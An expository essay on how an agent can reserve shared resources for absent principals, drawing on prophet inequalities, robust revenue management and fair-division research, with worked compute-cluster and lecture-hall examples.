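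Even with one unit, the guarantee improves if the principals don't arrive in the least favourable order. If all their values have the same distribution, the agent can guarantee about 0.745, and no rule can do better. If the values have different distributions but the principals arrive in random order, the best known guarantee is 0.690 (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*), and earlier work has shown that no rule can guarantee more than 0.7235.

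The agent can do better if it chooses the order in which it approaches principals. Peng and Tang (2026), in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D.*, give a rule that secures just over 0.745, less than 0.0005 below the known limit. The rule assigns each principal a random time and a threshold that depends on that time. They designed it so that each principal's chance of getting the resource is 0.745 times the chance that its value is the highest. An agent that sends out its own questions often controls the order, so this result may be more useful to it than to a seller who has to wait for customers. But the rule is meant for an agent that must decide on each answer before asking the next principal, since an agent that can collect all the answers first can pick the highest.

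### How little the agent needs to know

Most of these results hold with much less than a full forecast. The half-mean threshold needs only E[M]. Feng and colleagues show that this one number is also nearly enough when values have the same distribution, where it secures 0.7419. Their threshold starts high and falls to zero, slowly at first and then faster. Even a straight line works fairly well. If t is the share of the booking period that has passed, the agent can use the threshold

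E[M] × (1 − t).

A group that asks a quarter of the way through the week would then have to exceed 75% of E[M]. If the distributions are identical and arrival times are uniformly random, this rule guarantees an expected value of at least 0.69 of E[M].

The agent can also set its threshold using one past value for each principal. Wang (2018), in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples*, used the highest of these values and proved that this guarantees half the expected value of the best option, the most that can be guaranteed even with complete knowledge of the distributions. Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg (2019), in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples*, published this result and also showed that when all the values have the same distribution, the agent can get close to 0.745 of that expected value with a number of past values proportional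 to the number of principals.

| Order in which principals ask | Full distributions | Only the mean of the highest value | One past value per principal | Upper limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, possibly unfavourable | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Random | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.635 | 0.724 |
| Chosen by the agent | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.635 | 0.745 |
| Any order, identical distributions | 0.745 | 0.742 | 0.671 | 0.745 |

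The table gives the best guarantees these papers report. In the third row, the agent gets the two middle figures by choosing a random order. A few more past values would close most of the gap to the full-distribution results. Cristi and Ziliotto (2023) proved in *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples* that, for the last three rows, a fixed number of past values per principal gets the agent as close as it wants to the best possible ratio. That number depends on how close, but it doesn't grow with the number of principals.

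The proof for one past value is short. For any level z, let q be the probability that the highest current value exceeds z. The threshold is the highest of the past values, which come from the same distributions, so it also exceeds z with probability q.

If the threshold and the highest current value are both above z, each is equally likely to be the larger. The probability that both are above z and the highest current value is larger is therefore q²/2. In that case, the agent grants a request whose value is above the threshold, and so above z.

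If the threshold is not above z but some current value is, the agent reaches the first group whose value exceeds z unless an earlier group's value was above the threshold. The earlier groups' past and current values are all at most z and come from the same distributions, so the highest of them is a past value at least half the time. When it is, the agent refuses all the earlier groups and grants the request of the first group whose value exceeds z. This adds at least q(1 − q)/2.

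Together the two cases give a probability of at least q/2. So for every level z, the agent is at least half as likely as the prophet to obtain more than z, which means its average is at least half the prophet's. Zhang got the idea for this proof from ChatGPT, after about four minutes of computation, and later learned of a closely related argument in Ezra (2024), *Prophet Inequality from Samples*.

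In the example with two groups, an agent that relies on a single past value would get an average of 0.38, or 57.5% of the prophet's result, compared with 89% for the half-mean threshold. Most of the loss comes from afternoons when the past values were high and the hall stays empty. If the agent always grants the last request, the average rises to 0.58, or 87.5%. An agent that knows which request is the last should therefore never refuse it just because it falls below the threshold.

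When the items differ, as with three halls of different sizes, running a separate rule for each could give all three to a group that values them highly but needs only one. *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* (2026) solves this by first choosing which item each principal will compete for and then running a separate rule for each item. With this method, one past value per principal is again enough for a guarantee.

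### Values with a common cause

The discussion so far assumes that each principal's value is independent of the others', but values can share a common cause. At a research institute, for example, a single conference deadline can make every team's work urgent at once. Correa, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) study two simple forms of this correlation in *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities*. In both, the agent sees each principal's total value but can't tell how much of it comes from the common cause.

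If the cause adds the same amount to every value, the agent can guarantee 0.41 of the prophet's average with a single threshold, provided it always grants the last request. No rule of this kind can guarantee 0.475, and it is not yet known whether another kind of rule can guarantee half.

If the cause multiplies every value by the same factor, no rule can guarantee more than 1/n, where n is the number of principals. Picking a principal at random in advance guarantees as much. In the example behind this result, values tend to rise steeply from one principal to the next, so the agent can't tell whether it has reached the highest value or a higher one will follow.

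In either case the agent can recover the guarantee of one half by finding out about the common cause before it makes any decisions. Once it knows how much the deadline adds to every team's value, or what factor it multiplies that value by, only the independent differences between teams remain unknown. Checking the conference's website could help more than asking the teams another round of questions. When values tend to move in opposite directions, the agent does at least as well as with independent values, according to a 1987 result cited by Correa and colleagues.

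### Using an imperfect prediction

The agent may also have a prediction for the particular week, such as an early report from the field that the trial seems to be going well. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi, 2026) considers predictions of the highest value that will occur. It assumes the prediction is never above the true value and always at least a fraction α of it. The agent chooses a base threshold from its ordinary forecast, then uses the higher of that threshold and the prediction.

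If the agent knows α, which measures how good the prediction is, it can secure 1/(2 − α) of the prophet's average. This is one half if the prediction is useless, two thirds if α is 0.5, and the whole average if the prediction is exact. If the agent doesn't know α, it can still secure one half when the prediction is useless and three quarters when it is exact. Any rule that secures more than three quarters when the prediction is exact must secure less than one half when it is useless.

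The usual thresholds can make an agent ignore a good prediction. Suppose the first group values the hall at 1, and the second values it at either 2 or 0 with equal probability. The median threshold is 2, so the agent refuses the first group even when it has an exact prediction that the second will value the hall at 0. It gets an average of 1, while the prophet gets 1.5. With a base of 1, the agent would follow the prediction and match the prophet. Brüstle and colleagues therefore set the base low enough that the outcomes above it account for three quarters of the prophet's average.

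The assumption that predictions are never too high is a serious restriction for an agent that relies on its principals' own reports. If there is no limit on how far a prediction can exceed the truth, the fractions secured when it is right and when it is wrong can't add up to more than one. If the agent knows that reports exceed the truth by at most 20%, it can divide them by 1.2 and keep a slightly weaker guarantee. Without a known limit, it needs predictions from a source with no stake in the result.

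### Absent principals without a record

The strongest reason to doubt all of these rules is that they need some information about what absent principals are likely to want. The agent has a record for a team that used the machines after each of its last five field trials, but it doesn't have even one past value for a researcher who joins next month and has never made a request.

The rule based on past values is a partial answer, because the agent needs only the highest past value and doesn't need to know whose it was. Suppose similar groups compete for the hall every month, and some are always newcomers. The agent can use last month's highest value as this month's threshold without knowing anything about this month's individual newcomers. Zhang notes that the guarantee holds whenever the threshold is an independent draw from the distribution of the highest value.

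This works only if the agent knows last month's highest value. If it granted the hall on Tuesday, groups that would have asked on Thursday probably saw that the hall was taken and didn't ask. The record then leaves out some of the highest values, so the threshold will tend to be too low. The agent could avoid this by continuing to invite requests after granting the hall, but it would be asking people to spend time on requests it can't grant.

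Airlines face a similar problem with rare itineraries. Many itineraries in a large network have so few passengers that the chance of a booking estimated from past data is close to zero, yet together they bring in a lot of revenue. McGill and van Ryzin see no way to forecast these itineraries individually and conclude that airlines have to forecast them in groups.

Pooling possible claims can justify a reserve when no single claim would. Suppose 20 small teams each have an independent 5% chance of needing one machine-day this month, and such a claim is worth 3. An agent that considered each team separately would reserve nothing, because 5% is below one third. But there is a 64% chance that at least one team needs a day and a 26% chance that two or more do. Only the first of these exceeds one third, so the agent should keep one day for the whole group. A newcomer who resembles these teams could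 share that reserve, but the agent has to decide who counts as similar, and a newcomer with unusual needs would get little from it.

Even with a long record, the agent can misjudge demand if the record shows only what teams received. Suppose the absent team in the compute example has never had more than 30 days, because earlier schedules reserved no more than that. Its recorded use would then be exactly 30 days about two-thirds of the time and never higher. An agent that took this for the team's true demand would reserve 30 days again and get an expected total of 145 instead of 160. It could not correct the error by collecting more records of the same kind.

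Van Ryzin and McGill, in *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, avoid this problem without forecasting demand. The agent looks only at how often past claims filled the reserve. Under Littlewood's rule, a reserve in the compute example should fill one time in three. A reserve of 30 days fills two times in three, so it is too small. The agent could raise the reserve by two steps each time it fills and lower it by one step each time it doesn't. These moves balance when the reserve fills a third of the time, which happens at 60 days. Van Ryzin and McGill prove that adjustments of this general kind, which shrink over time, lead to the best protection levels.

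This method suits an agent that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly while demand stays fairly stable. An institute that plans its machines every ten days gets about 36 chances a year to adjust, but a team back from its first field trial may need machines only once. If no similar team has asked before, the agent may know only the largest claim the team could make.

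## Reserving against the worst case

An agent that knows only the largest claim an absent team could make can still compare reserves by their worst outcomes. For each possible reserve, it finds the level of demand at which it would achieve the smallest fraction of what it could have achieved by knowing the demand in advance. It then picks the reserve for which that fraction is highest. In the compute example, this gives a reserve of 40 days, fewer than the 60 that Littlewood's rule gives.

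### The imagined adversary

Mathematicians often describe this method as a game against an opponent. *Robust Revenue Management with Limited Information* (Lan, 2008) describes an adversary who knows the agent's rule and chooses the number and order of requests to make it perform as badly as possible. Nobody at the institute is trying to do this, but imagining an adversary is a way to check every sequence of requests at once, because a guarantee that holds for the worst sequence holds for all the others.

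Lan proves that a rule with fixed limits does worst when the least valuable requests come first, since the agent would grant a valuable request at once if it came early. The compute example already has this order, so the adversary can choose only the size of the absent team's claim. Suppose the claim can be anything from 0 to 100 days, rather than at most 90.

### A reserve of 40 days

Let y be the number of days in reserve. If the absent team claims nothing, the agent gets 100 − y from the present teams, and the hindsight optimum is 100. If the team claims all 100 days, the agent gets (100 − y) + 3y, and the hindsight optimum is 300. The two fractions are

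(100 − y)/100 and (100 + 2y)/300.

A larger reserve lowers the first fraction and raises the second, so the agent gets the best guarantee where they are equal, at y = 40. It then secures 60% of the best possible total both with no claim (60 out of 100) and with a claim for everything (60 + 120 = 180 out of 300). Every demand in between gives a higher fraction, such as 120 out of 140 (86%) for 20 days or 180 out of 240 (75%) for 70 days.

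Ball and Queyranne proved the general result for two classes of claim. Let r be the value of the lower class divided by the value of the higher, which is 1/3 here. If the agent grants at most a fraction x of the resource to the lower class, it secures x when no higher claims come and rx + (1 − x) when they could fill everything. These are equal at

x = 1/(2 − r),

which is also the fraction of the hindsight optimum that the agent secures.

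No online algorithm can guarantee more than 60% of the optimum. Suppose the present teams ask for all 100 days and the adversary sees how many the agent grants. If the agent grants fewer than 60, the adversary sends no more requests, and the agent gets less than 60% of the optimum. If it grants more than 60, the adversary requests another 100 days worth 3 each, and the agent gets less than 180 out of a possible 300, which is again below 60%. Choosing the reserve at random doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the average number of days granted.

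The reserve grows with the value of the late claims but never exceeds half of the resource. If late claims are worth 1.5 each, the agent reserves 25 days and secures 75%. If they are worth 10, it reserves 47 days and secures 53%. Littlewood's rule would reserve 90 days in that last case if every demand up to 100 were equally likely. The rules differ so much because, under the competitive ratio, losing half of a small total is as bad as losing half of a large one.

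A lecture hall can't be split 60 to 40, but the agent can use the same numbers as probabilities. Suppose the first group values the hall at 1, and a second group worth 3 may or may not follow. The agent grants the first request with probability 0.6. On average, it gets 0.6 out of 1 if nobody else comes and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 out of 3 if the second group does, which is 60% in both cases. Ma, Simchi-Levi and Teo show in *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (2018) that a threshold drawn at random once and then kept gives the best possible guarantee for any list of values. They also warn that results under such a rule vary widely. In this example, the hall stays empty 40% of the time if only the first group comes.

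### When the value of later claims is also unknown

The reserve of 40 depends on the agent knowing that late claims are worth 3. Suppose it knows only that each claim is worth between 1 and 3, and that several may arrive one after another. Claims worth slightly more than 1 could use up the whole reserve before any worth 3 arrived. The agent would end up with about 100 in value out of a possible 300.

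To prevent this, the agent can set days aside for each level of value. If claims can be worth only 1, 2 or 3, it should open 54.5 days to everyone, keep 27.3 for claims worth at least 2, and keep the last 18.2 for claims worth 3. If claims arrive lowest value first, with enough at each value to fill every machine, each block brings in about 54.5 (54.5 × 1, 27.3 × 2 and 18.2 × 3), while the hindsight optimum rises from 100 to 200 to 300. The agent therefore has at least 54.5% of the hindsight optimum wherever the adversary stops.

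The same reasoning works when a claim can have any value between 1 and R, where R now stands for the highest possible value. For each small rise in value near v, the agent sets aside a number of days proportional to 1/v. Adding up 1/v from 1 to R gives the natural logarithm of R, written ln R, and the guarantee becomes

1/(1 + ln R).

For R = 3 this is 0.48. Ma and colleagues obtain this ratio with randomised prices and credit it to Ball and Queyranne. An agent that can see each claim's value can achieve it with nested limits, under which claims worth v or less may together take at most a fraction (1 + ln v)/(1 + ln R) of the resource:

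| Value of claims | Most days they may take together, for R = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| Up to 1.5 | 67 |
| Up to 2 | 81 |
| Up to 2.5 | 91 |
| Up to 3 | 100 |

The agent's threshold therefore rises as the machines fill up. After granting 48 days, it accepts only claims worth more than 1, and after granting 81, it accepts only claims worth more than 2.

The guarantee shrinks slowly as the range widens. It is 30% if claims can be worth up to 10 and 18% if they can be worth up to 100. Serving everyone in order of arrival would guarantee only 10% and 1%. With no upper limit on value, the guarantee falls to zero, so an institute that wants its agent to offer any such guarantee has to cap the value it will recognise in a single machine-day.

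The drop from 60% to 48% comes from the possibility of many late claims with rising values. If the robotics team is the only absent principal and all its days have the same value, a reserve of 40 still secures 60%, even if the agent knows only that this value is between 1 and 3. For example, if the team claims 100 days worth 2 each, the agent gets 140 out of a possible 200, or 70%.

### Using limits on demand

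An agent often knows something about the size of a claim even when it can't assign probabilities to it. Lan's thesis gives formulas for the best fixed limits when the agent knows only the smallest and largest possible demand in each class. No other rule, even a randomised one, can guarantee a larger fraction from the same information.

In the compute example, the absent team's demand can't exceed 90 days, so the hindsight optimum is at most 280. A reserve of 37.5 days secures the same share of the optimum in both extreme cases, which raises the guarantee from 60% to 62.5%. Knowing the team's minimum demand helps much more. If the agent knows the team will need between 30 and 60 days, it should reserve about 48, which secures 89% of the optimum at both ends of the range.

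These limits have to be reliable. If the trial fails and the team needs nothing, a reserve of 48 days leaves the agent with 52% of the optimum, less than it could have guaranteed with no information. The agent should use 30 as a lower limit only if it has ruled out a failed trial.

The agent can also raise its guarantee partway through if requests don't arrive in the worst order, which Lan describes as the adversary making a mistake. Suppose a claim for 20 days worth 3 each arrives before the present teams ask for anything, and the agent grants it. Under the original limit, the present teams could still take 60 of the remaining 80 days, and the guarantee would stay at 60%. If the agent recalculates, counting the 60 in value it has already secured, it reserves about 39 of the remaining 80 days and can guarantee 72%.

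### The charge of excessive caution

Airlines have been slow to adopt rules of this kind. *Adaptive Robust Capacity Control with Adjustable Regret* (Lan, 2023) reports a practitioner's view that this is mainly because the rules are too conservative and too inflexible. A conservative rule designed for rare disasters can lose revenue on ordinary flights.

In the compute example, the loss on ordinary days is small. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90, a reserve of 40 yields 153 on average, compared with 160 for Littlewood's 60. In return, the agent gets 60 instead of 40 when the absent team claims nothing. "Cautious" here means avoiding a result that is a very small fraction of the optimum, which doesn't always require a larger reserve.

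The loss is much greater when the agent has good evidence that one extreme is unlikely. Suppose the team has a 5% chance of needing all 100 days and otherwise needs none. Reserving nothing yields 100 on average, while reserving 40 days yields only 66, because the rule doesn't take the 5% into account. An agent with good records should use them. Ball and Queyranne recommend their method as a complement to statistical forecasting when conditions are changing or very uncertain.

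### Combining a forecast with a guarantee

The agent can use a forecast without trusting it completely. Researchers evaluate rules that do this with two measures. *Consistency* is the smallest fraction of the hindsight optimum that a rule achieves when the forecast is right. *Robustness* is the smallest fraction it achieves whatever happens, which is the ordinary competitive ratio.

Suppose a forecast puts the absent team's demand at exactly 70 days, but the true demand could be anything from 0 to 100.

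| Days reserved | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Each additional ten days in reserve raises consistency by about eight percentage points and lowers robustness by ten. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff, because it makes only one decision before it learns the demand. But it can set the minimum robustness it needs and then follow the forecast as far as that minimum allows. If it must always secure at least half of the optimum, it should reserve 50 days.

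*Single-Leg Revenue Management with Advice* (Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar, 2024) solves this problem for any number of classes. In its main example, an airline has 100 seats, four fares from $100 to $800, and a forecast of demand for each fare. Without the forecast, no rule can guarantee more than 40% of the optimal revenue. If the airline accepts a guarantee slightly below 40%, it can earn considerably more when the forecast is right.

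The best rule sometimes has to switch protection levels partway through. The airline might then refuse a customer and later accept someone else at the same fare. Teams at an institute would probably see this as unfair. But Balseiro and colleagues found in simulations that fixed protection levels do just as well for most forecasts.

They also prove that the results of fixed levels worsen in proportion to the forecast error, so a small error does only limited harm. In the compute example with 50 days reserved and a forecast of 70, the agent secures 83% if the forecast is exact, 77% if the true demand is 80, and 91% if it is 60. By comparison, limits on demand like those in Lan's thesis offer no guarantee once the true demand falls outside them.

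Forecasting a range can work better than forecasting a single number. In *Online Resource Allocation with Convex-set Machine-Learned Advice*, Golrezaei, Jaillet and Zhou (2026) let the agent start from a set of plausible demands, such as the smallest range that covers 90% of past observations. Their rule also adjusts the reserve to the number of low-value requests so far. When there have been few, a large reserve does little harm because the agent has hardly had to refuse anyone. As more arrive, an unused reserve would waste more, so the rule can reduce it by at most one unit for each unit requested.

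They tested the rule by simulation with late claims worth three times as much as early ones, as in the compute example. Low-value requests always came first. The table shows results for forecasts based on only ten past observations:

| Rule | Average fraction of the optimum | Lowest fraction in the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Queyranne's fixed reserve | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Forecast of a single number | 0.85 | 0.45 |
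| Forecast range, highest possible consistency | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Forecast range, consistency target 10% lower | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The figures in the last column come from batches of 100 simulated cases, so they can be higher than 0.60, the most that any rule can guarantee for all possible demands. The results still support the criticism that the fixed reserve is too cautious, because it did worse than the forecast range on both measures. They also show the danger of relying on a single number, which gave a good average but the worst low point.

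Lowering the consistency target by 10% reduced the average slightly and raised the low point. Lowering it by 20% reduced the average much more, to 0.82, and brought the low point back down to 0.64. Golrezaei and colleagues suggest the 10% reduction for users who care about bad cases. Using 100 past observations instead of ten improved the results for the forecast range by only about one to five percentage points, so an agent with a short record of similar claims can already do much better than one that ignores its record. Ranges produced by neural networks typically needed at least 1,000 observations to become stable.

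### Measuring regret instead

Part of the caution comes from measuring the worst case as a fraction. *Regret* is the difference between the hindsight optimum and what the agent actually gets. In the compute example with demand up to 100, a reserve of y days leads to a regret of y if the absent team claims nothing, because those days are wasted. If the team claims everything, each of the 100 − y days it doesn't get loses 2. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when

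y = 2 × (100 − y),

which gives a reserve of about 67 days.

An agent could also try to make its lowest possible total as high as it can. It would then reserve nothing, since serving the present teams in full yields 100 whatever happens. "Preparing for the worst" can thus mean three quite different reserves:

| What the agent protects in the worst case | Days reserved | Lowest fraction of the optimum | Largest regret | Average total if demand is equally likely to be 0 to 90 |
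|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its total | 0 | 0.33 | 200 | 100 |
| Its fraction of the optimum | 40 | 0.60 | 120 | 153 |
| Its regret | 67 | 0.33 | 67 | 159 |

When there are only two classes, the regret-based reserve equals the one Littlewood's rule would give if every demand from 0 to 100 were equally likely, whatever the late claims are worth. An agent that minimises its largest regret therefore does well on average when demand is spread evenly, even though it has made no forecast. But if the absent team needs nothing, the agent gets only a third of the optimum. Lan's thesis shows that with any number of classes, the regret-based rule reserves at least as much for the more valuable claims as the rule based on fractions.

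Lan's 2023 paper replaces the choice between these measures with one adjustable number, β. The agent multiplies the hindsight optimum by β, subtracts its own result, and minimizes the largest such difference. In the compute example, the reserve is about 67 × β days for β up to 1.5. Setting β to 0 reserves nothing, 0.6 gives the reserve of 40 days, and 1 gives the regret-based reserve. If the agent keeps having to refuse valuable late claims, it can raise β for the next schedule.

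Lan tested this in simulations of a flight with 124 seats and four fares. The best value of β was 0.43 when demand was weak, 1.03 when medium and 1.6 when strong. With these values, average revenue was within 2% of what Belobaba's forecast-based shortcuts earned. With β fixed at 1, it was up to 4.4% lower. But Lan found the best values by comparing revenue across thousands of simulated flights, so to get the same results, an agent would need to know roughly whether demand would be weak or strong.

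## Reserving a fair share for each absent party

An agent can also set its reserve without estimating how much value the absent team would add. Under this approach, the robotics team has a claim to part of the machines simply because it is one of the agent's principals, just as an heir who is abroad when the family divides an estate still has a claim to a share. The size of an equal share depends on who counts as a claimant. The agent would reserve 50 machine-days if the present teams count as one party and the robotics team as another, but only 20 if there were four present teams and each counted separately.

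The value of the robotics team's work plays no part in this calculation. The table compares the equal share with Littlewood's rule when the team's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 days:

| Value of each late day | Littlewood's reserve | Average total with Littlewood's reserve | Average total with 50 days reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 108 | 104 |
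| 3 | 60 | 160 | 158 |
| 10 | 81 | 465 | 411 |

At a value of 3, equal sharing loses almost nothing. At 0.5, it loses about a third of the total value because it reserves machines for work half as useful as what the present teams would have done with them. Someone who thinks the machines should be divided by fair shares, rather than to maximize total value, will accept that loss.

### Proportional and envy-free shares

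Much of the theory of fair shares comes from the mathematics of dividing a cake. *Online cake cutting* (Walsh, 2011) gives the two standard definitions. A division among n people is *proportional* if each of them thinks their own piece is worth at least 1/n of the whole cake. It is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's piece to their own. If the whole cake goes to the n people, an envy-free division is also proportional, because anyone who values their own piece at less than 1/n must value someone else's at more. With three or more people, a proportional division may not be envy-free, since someone with a third of the cake can still envy a neighbour who has half.

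A 50/50 split of the machine-days meets both definitions in the compute example, but only because the machine-days are interchangeable. Walsh proves that when people want different parts of the cake, no procedure can guarantee meeting either definition if someone leaves with a piece before the last person arrives, because the last person may want only that piece. Suppose the agent gives the present teams all ten machines for the first five days and reserves the last five days for the robotics team. If the robotics team's results are due on the fourth day, its 50 machine-days are useless to it.

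### What waiting can and can't protect

In Walsh's model, the procedure can either give someone a piece or wait for the next person to arrive. It can't always wait, since that would make the problem an ordinary division with everyone present. One of his procedures adapts the rule that one person cuts and the other chooses. Whoever is present cuts a slice, and the next arrival either takes it or leaves it to the cutter.

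Walsh suggests using the procedure to divide telescope time. Suppose three astronomers share a 12-hour night. Ana can use only the last six hours, Ben only the last eight, and Chloe only the first nine. Ana arrives first and cuts off the first eight hours, which contain a third of the time she can use. Ben arrives next and takes this slice because it contains half of his usable time. Ana then cuts off the next two hours, which Chloe takes when she arrives. Ana keeps the final two.

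Ana has a third of her usable time and Ben has half of his. Chloe has one hour out of nine, which she accepts because it is the only time left that night that she can use. Waiting let Ben compare his needs with Ana's before either of them left, but it didn't help Chloe, who arrived after Ben had gone.

The procedure does satisfy a weaker kind of proportionality, in which each person gets a fair share of whatever remains when they arrive. It also ensures that nobody envies a piece that someone else receives in their presence. These properties offer very little protection to absent parties. *Online Cake Cutting* (Walsh, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, points out that giving the entire cake to the first arrival satisfies both properties, because later arrivals then get a fair share of nothing. An agent that gave all 100 machine-days to the teams present tonight would satisfy them too.

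People who are present can also collude against those who aren't. In another of Walsh's procedures, a knife moves slowly across the cake and the first person to call "stop" gets the piece it has passed over. Two people who arrive early can agree to stay silent until that piece is worth three quarters of the cake to both of them, and then split it in private. Cut-and-choose resists this because each person has to cut before the next one arrives.

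Walsh compared both procedures with their ordinary versions on 10,000 random cakes for each group size. With eight people, online cut-and-choose gave an average value within about 20% of the same method's when everyone is present. The worst-off person did much worse in large groups, because late arrivals were likely to find little of value left. An agent that reported only average satisfaction would not show how poorly that person did.

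### Holding 1/n for each party still to come

In *No Agent Left Behind*, Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014) get a stronger guarantee by assuming that everyone needs the same types of resources, each person in their own fixed proportions, such as two processors for every unit of memory. People arrive one at a time and stay. The agent knows from the start how many people will come, and it can add to anyone's allocation later but can't take anything back. One example is a research cluster that a university's professors share.

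Their basic condition is that everyone, on arrival, gets something at least as good as 1/n of every resource. When k of the n parties have arrived, the other n − k may each need a full 1/n of the same resource, so the agent can hand out at most k/n of it. With one of two parties present, the limit is half, which gives the reserve of 50. With four of five present, the limit is 80%.

Kash and colleagues also want the agent to hand out the full k/n of at least one resource, since otherwise the people present could have more without reducing anyone else's share. This condition conflicts with envy-freeness. Suppose three teams will share a cluster's processors and memory. Team A needs a share of the processors nine times as large as its share of the memory, and team B needs the reverse. Once both have arrived, the agent should hand out two thirds of one of the resources. That requires giving at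 least one team 60% of the resource it mainly needs, because 0.6 + 0.6/9 = 2/3. If that team is A and a third team then arrives with the same needs as A, only a third of the processors remains. The newcomer gets its guaranteed third but envies A, which has 60%.

The agent could prevent the envy by giving A and B each about 47% of the resource they mainly need, but it would then hold back 47% of both resources instead of 33%. Kash and colleagues have a mechanism for each choice. One holds back enough to prevent envy, while the other hands out the full k/n and lets a newcomer envy an earlier arrival, provided the earlier arrival has received nothing since the newcomer came. Both guarantee everyone at least 1/n and give no one a reason to lie about their needs.

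If the agent can take resources back, it can keep shares fairly equal while disturbing few existing holders. An earlier algorithm achieves the best possible fairness by disturbing one existing holder each time someone arrives. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* (Friedman, Psomas and Vardi, 2017) shows that fairness declines only logarithmically with the longest period in which the agent is not allowed to disturb anyone.

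### The food pantry and the trade-off between envy and waste

Often the agent doesn't know how many absent parties there are. The Food Bank of the Southern Tier in New York State has this problem with its mobile pantry, a truck that serves seventy locations. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021) models the truck as carrying B units of food to T stops in a fixed order. At each stop, the operator sees how many people have come, decides how much to give each of them, and drives on. The operator has only a rough idea, from past visits, of how many people to expect at later stops. In hindsight, the fair amount per person is B/N, where N is the total number of people at all the stops.

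The operator can't always give each person this amount. Suppose the truck has six units, one person is waiting at the first of two stops, and either one or two people will come to the second. The fair share is three units if one person comes and two if two come, but the operator has to decide how much to give the first person before finding out.

Sinclair and colleagues measure *envy* as the largest difference between what any two people receive, and *waste* as the food left at the end. Their algorithm, Guarded-Hope, sets two amounts per person in advance. The lower amount is what the truck could give everyone if turnout were unusually high. The upper amount exceeds it by L, the largest envy the operator is willing to allow. At each stop, everyone gets the upper amount if the food left afterward would still cover the lower amount for a high turnout at all later stops. Otherwise, everyone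 gets the lower amount.

Suppose the truck has 1,200 units and a high turnout would be 600 people, so the lower limit is 2 units each. The operator allows an envy of 0.5, which puts the upper limit at 2.5. A high turnout after the first stop would be 550 people, so the truck needs to leave that stop with 1,100 units. If 40 people are waiting there, giving them 2.5 units each uses 100, which leaves the 1,100. If 50 are waiting, 2.5 units each would use 125, so each of them gets 2.

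A smaller L makes the allocation more equal but leaves more food on the truck. Sinclair and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no algorithm can bring waste below the smaller of √T and 1/L. A rough calculation shows where 1/L comes from. With m stops to go, turnout typically varies by about √m people, so the operator has to hold about √m extra shares in case the stops are busy. If they turn out quiet, the operator can use up this surplus only by giving up to L extra to each of roughly m people. The amount left over is

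√m − L × m,

which is largest at m = 1/(4L²), where it equals 1/(4L). Halving the permitted envy therefore doubles the waste, until it reaches the level of about √T that comes with perfectly equal shares. Guarded-Hope comes close to this limit for any L the operator chooses.

The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations that used the food bank's 2019 averages. Turnout ranged from about 26 people at one senior living complex to about 315 in the town of Avoca. Guarded-Hope wasted less than a rule that always gave the lower amount. Rules that recalculated the fair share at every stop wasted nothing because they handed out everything left at the last stop, but people there could get far more or far less than everyone else.

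An institute could also use L to limit how unequal its allocations may be. It shouldn't expect waste to be as low, though, because one team's demand doesn't average out the way turnout across many stops does.

### When the reserve expires

An unused machine-day is lost, unlike canned food, which can stay on the truck. *Online Fair Allocation of Perishable Resources* (Banerjee, Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024) extends the pantry model to goods that spoil. It proves that everyone can get the full fair share only if the share of goods spoiled never exceeds the share of people who have arrived. For example, if 30% of the goods will have spoiled by some date, at least 30% of the people must have come by then. The operator must also give out the goods in the order they will spoil.

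In the institute's case, the present teams have half of the total claim and are there from the start. The robotics team can get its 50 machine-days only if it returns within five days, before more than half of the machine-days have expired. If it returns after eight, only 20 are left. To protect the team's share, the agent should give the present teams the early days and keep all ten machines free later. If the agent instead kept five machines free throughout, half of the reserve would have expired by the end of the fifth day.

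Uncertain expiry dates reduce what the operator can promise. In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, four people share three units of food, so each could have 0.75 if nothing spoiled. Once the operator allows for spoilage, it can promise each person only 0.375. In their simulations, the cautious algorithm had a much smaller basic allocation than rules that ignored spoilage, but it treated people more equally and wasted less. They also show that when spoilage is severe, allowing more envy doesn't reduce waste further.

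### Protecting shares with credits

If the same parties share a resource repeatedly, the agent can lend an absent party's share to others now and return it later, which protects the share without leaving the resource idle. Many systems instead make each round as equal as possible, but *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows that this can give parties with the same average demand very different totals. Under the paper's alternative, a party that lends resources in early rounds has priority in getting them back. The paper proves that a rule that treats everyone alike can combine this property with either full efficiency or protection against false reports of demand, but not both.

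Another approach gives each party credits to spend when it most needs the resource. Researchers compare a party's results with its *ideal utility*, the most it could get if it had the resource only for its fair share of the time and could choose when. If ten equal labs share a cluster, a lab's ideal utility is the value of having the cluster on the 10% of days when the lab needs it most.

No rule can guarantee all of this, because the labs' best days may fall on the same dates. Suppose each lab has an urgent job on a random tenth of days. On 35% of days, no lab has one. On the other 65%, the cluster can run only one job, even if several labs need it, so the labs get 65% of their ideal on average. With very many labs, the average falls to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

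For several years, the best guarantee that held regardless of what the other parties did was one half. Lin, Hall and colleagues raised it to 59% in *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), using an auction in which labs bid their credits. The improvement comes from bidding random amounts, because if a lab always bids the same amount, its rivals know exactly how much they need to bid to beat it.

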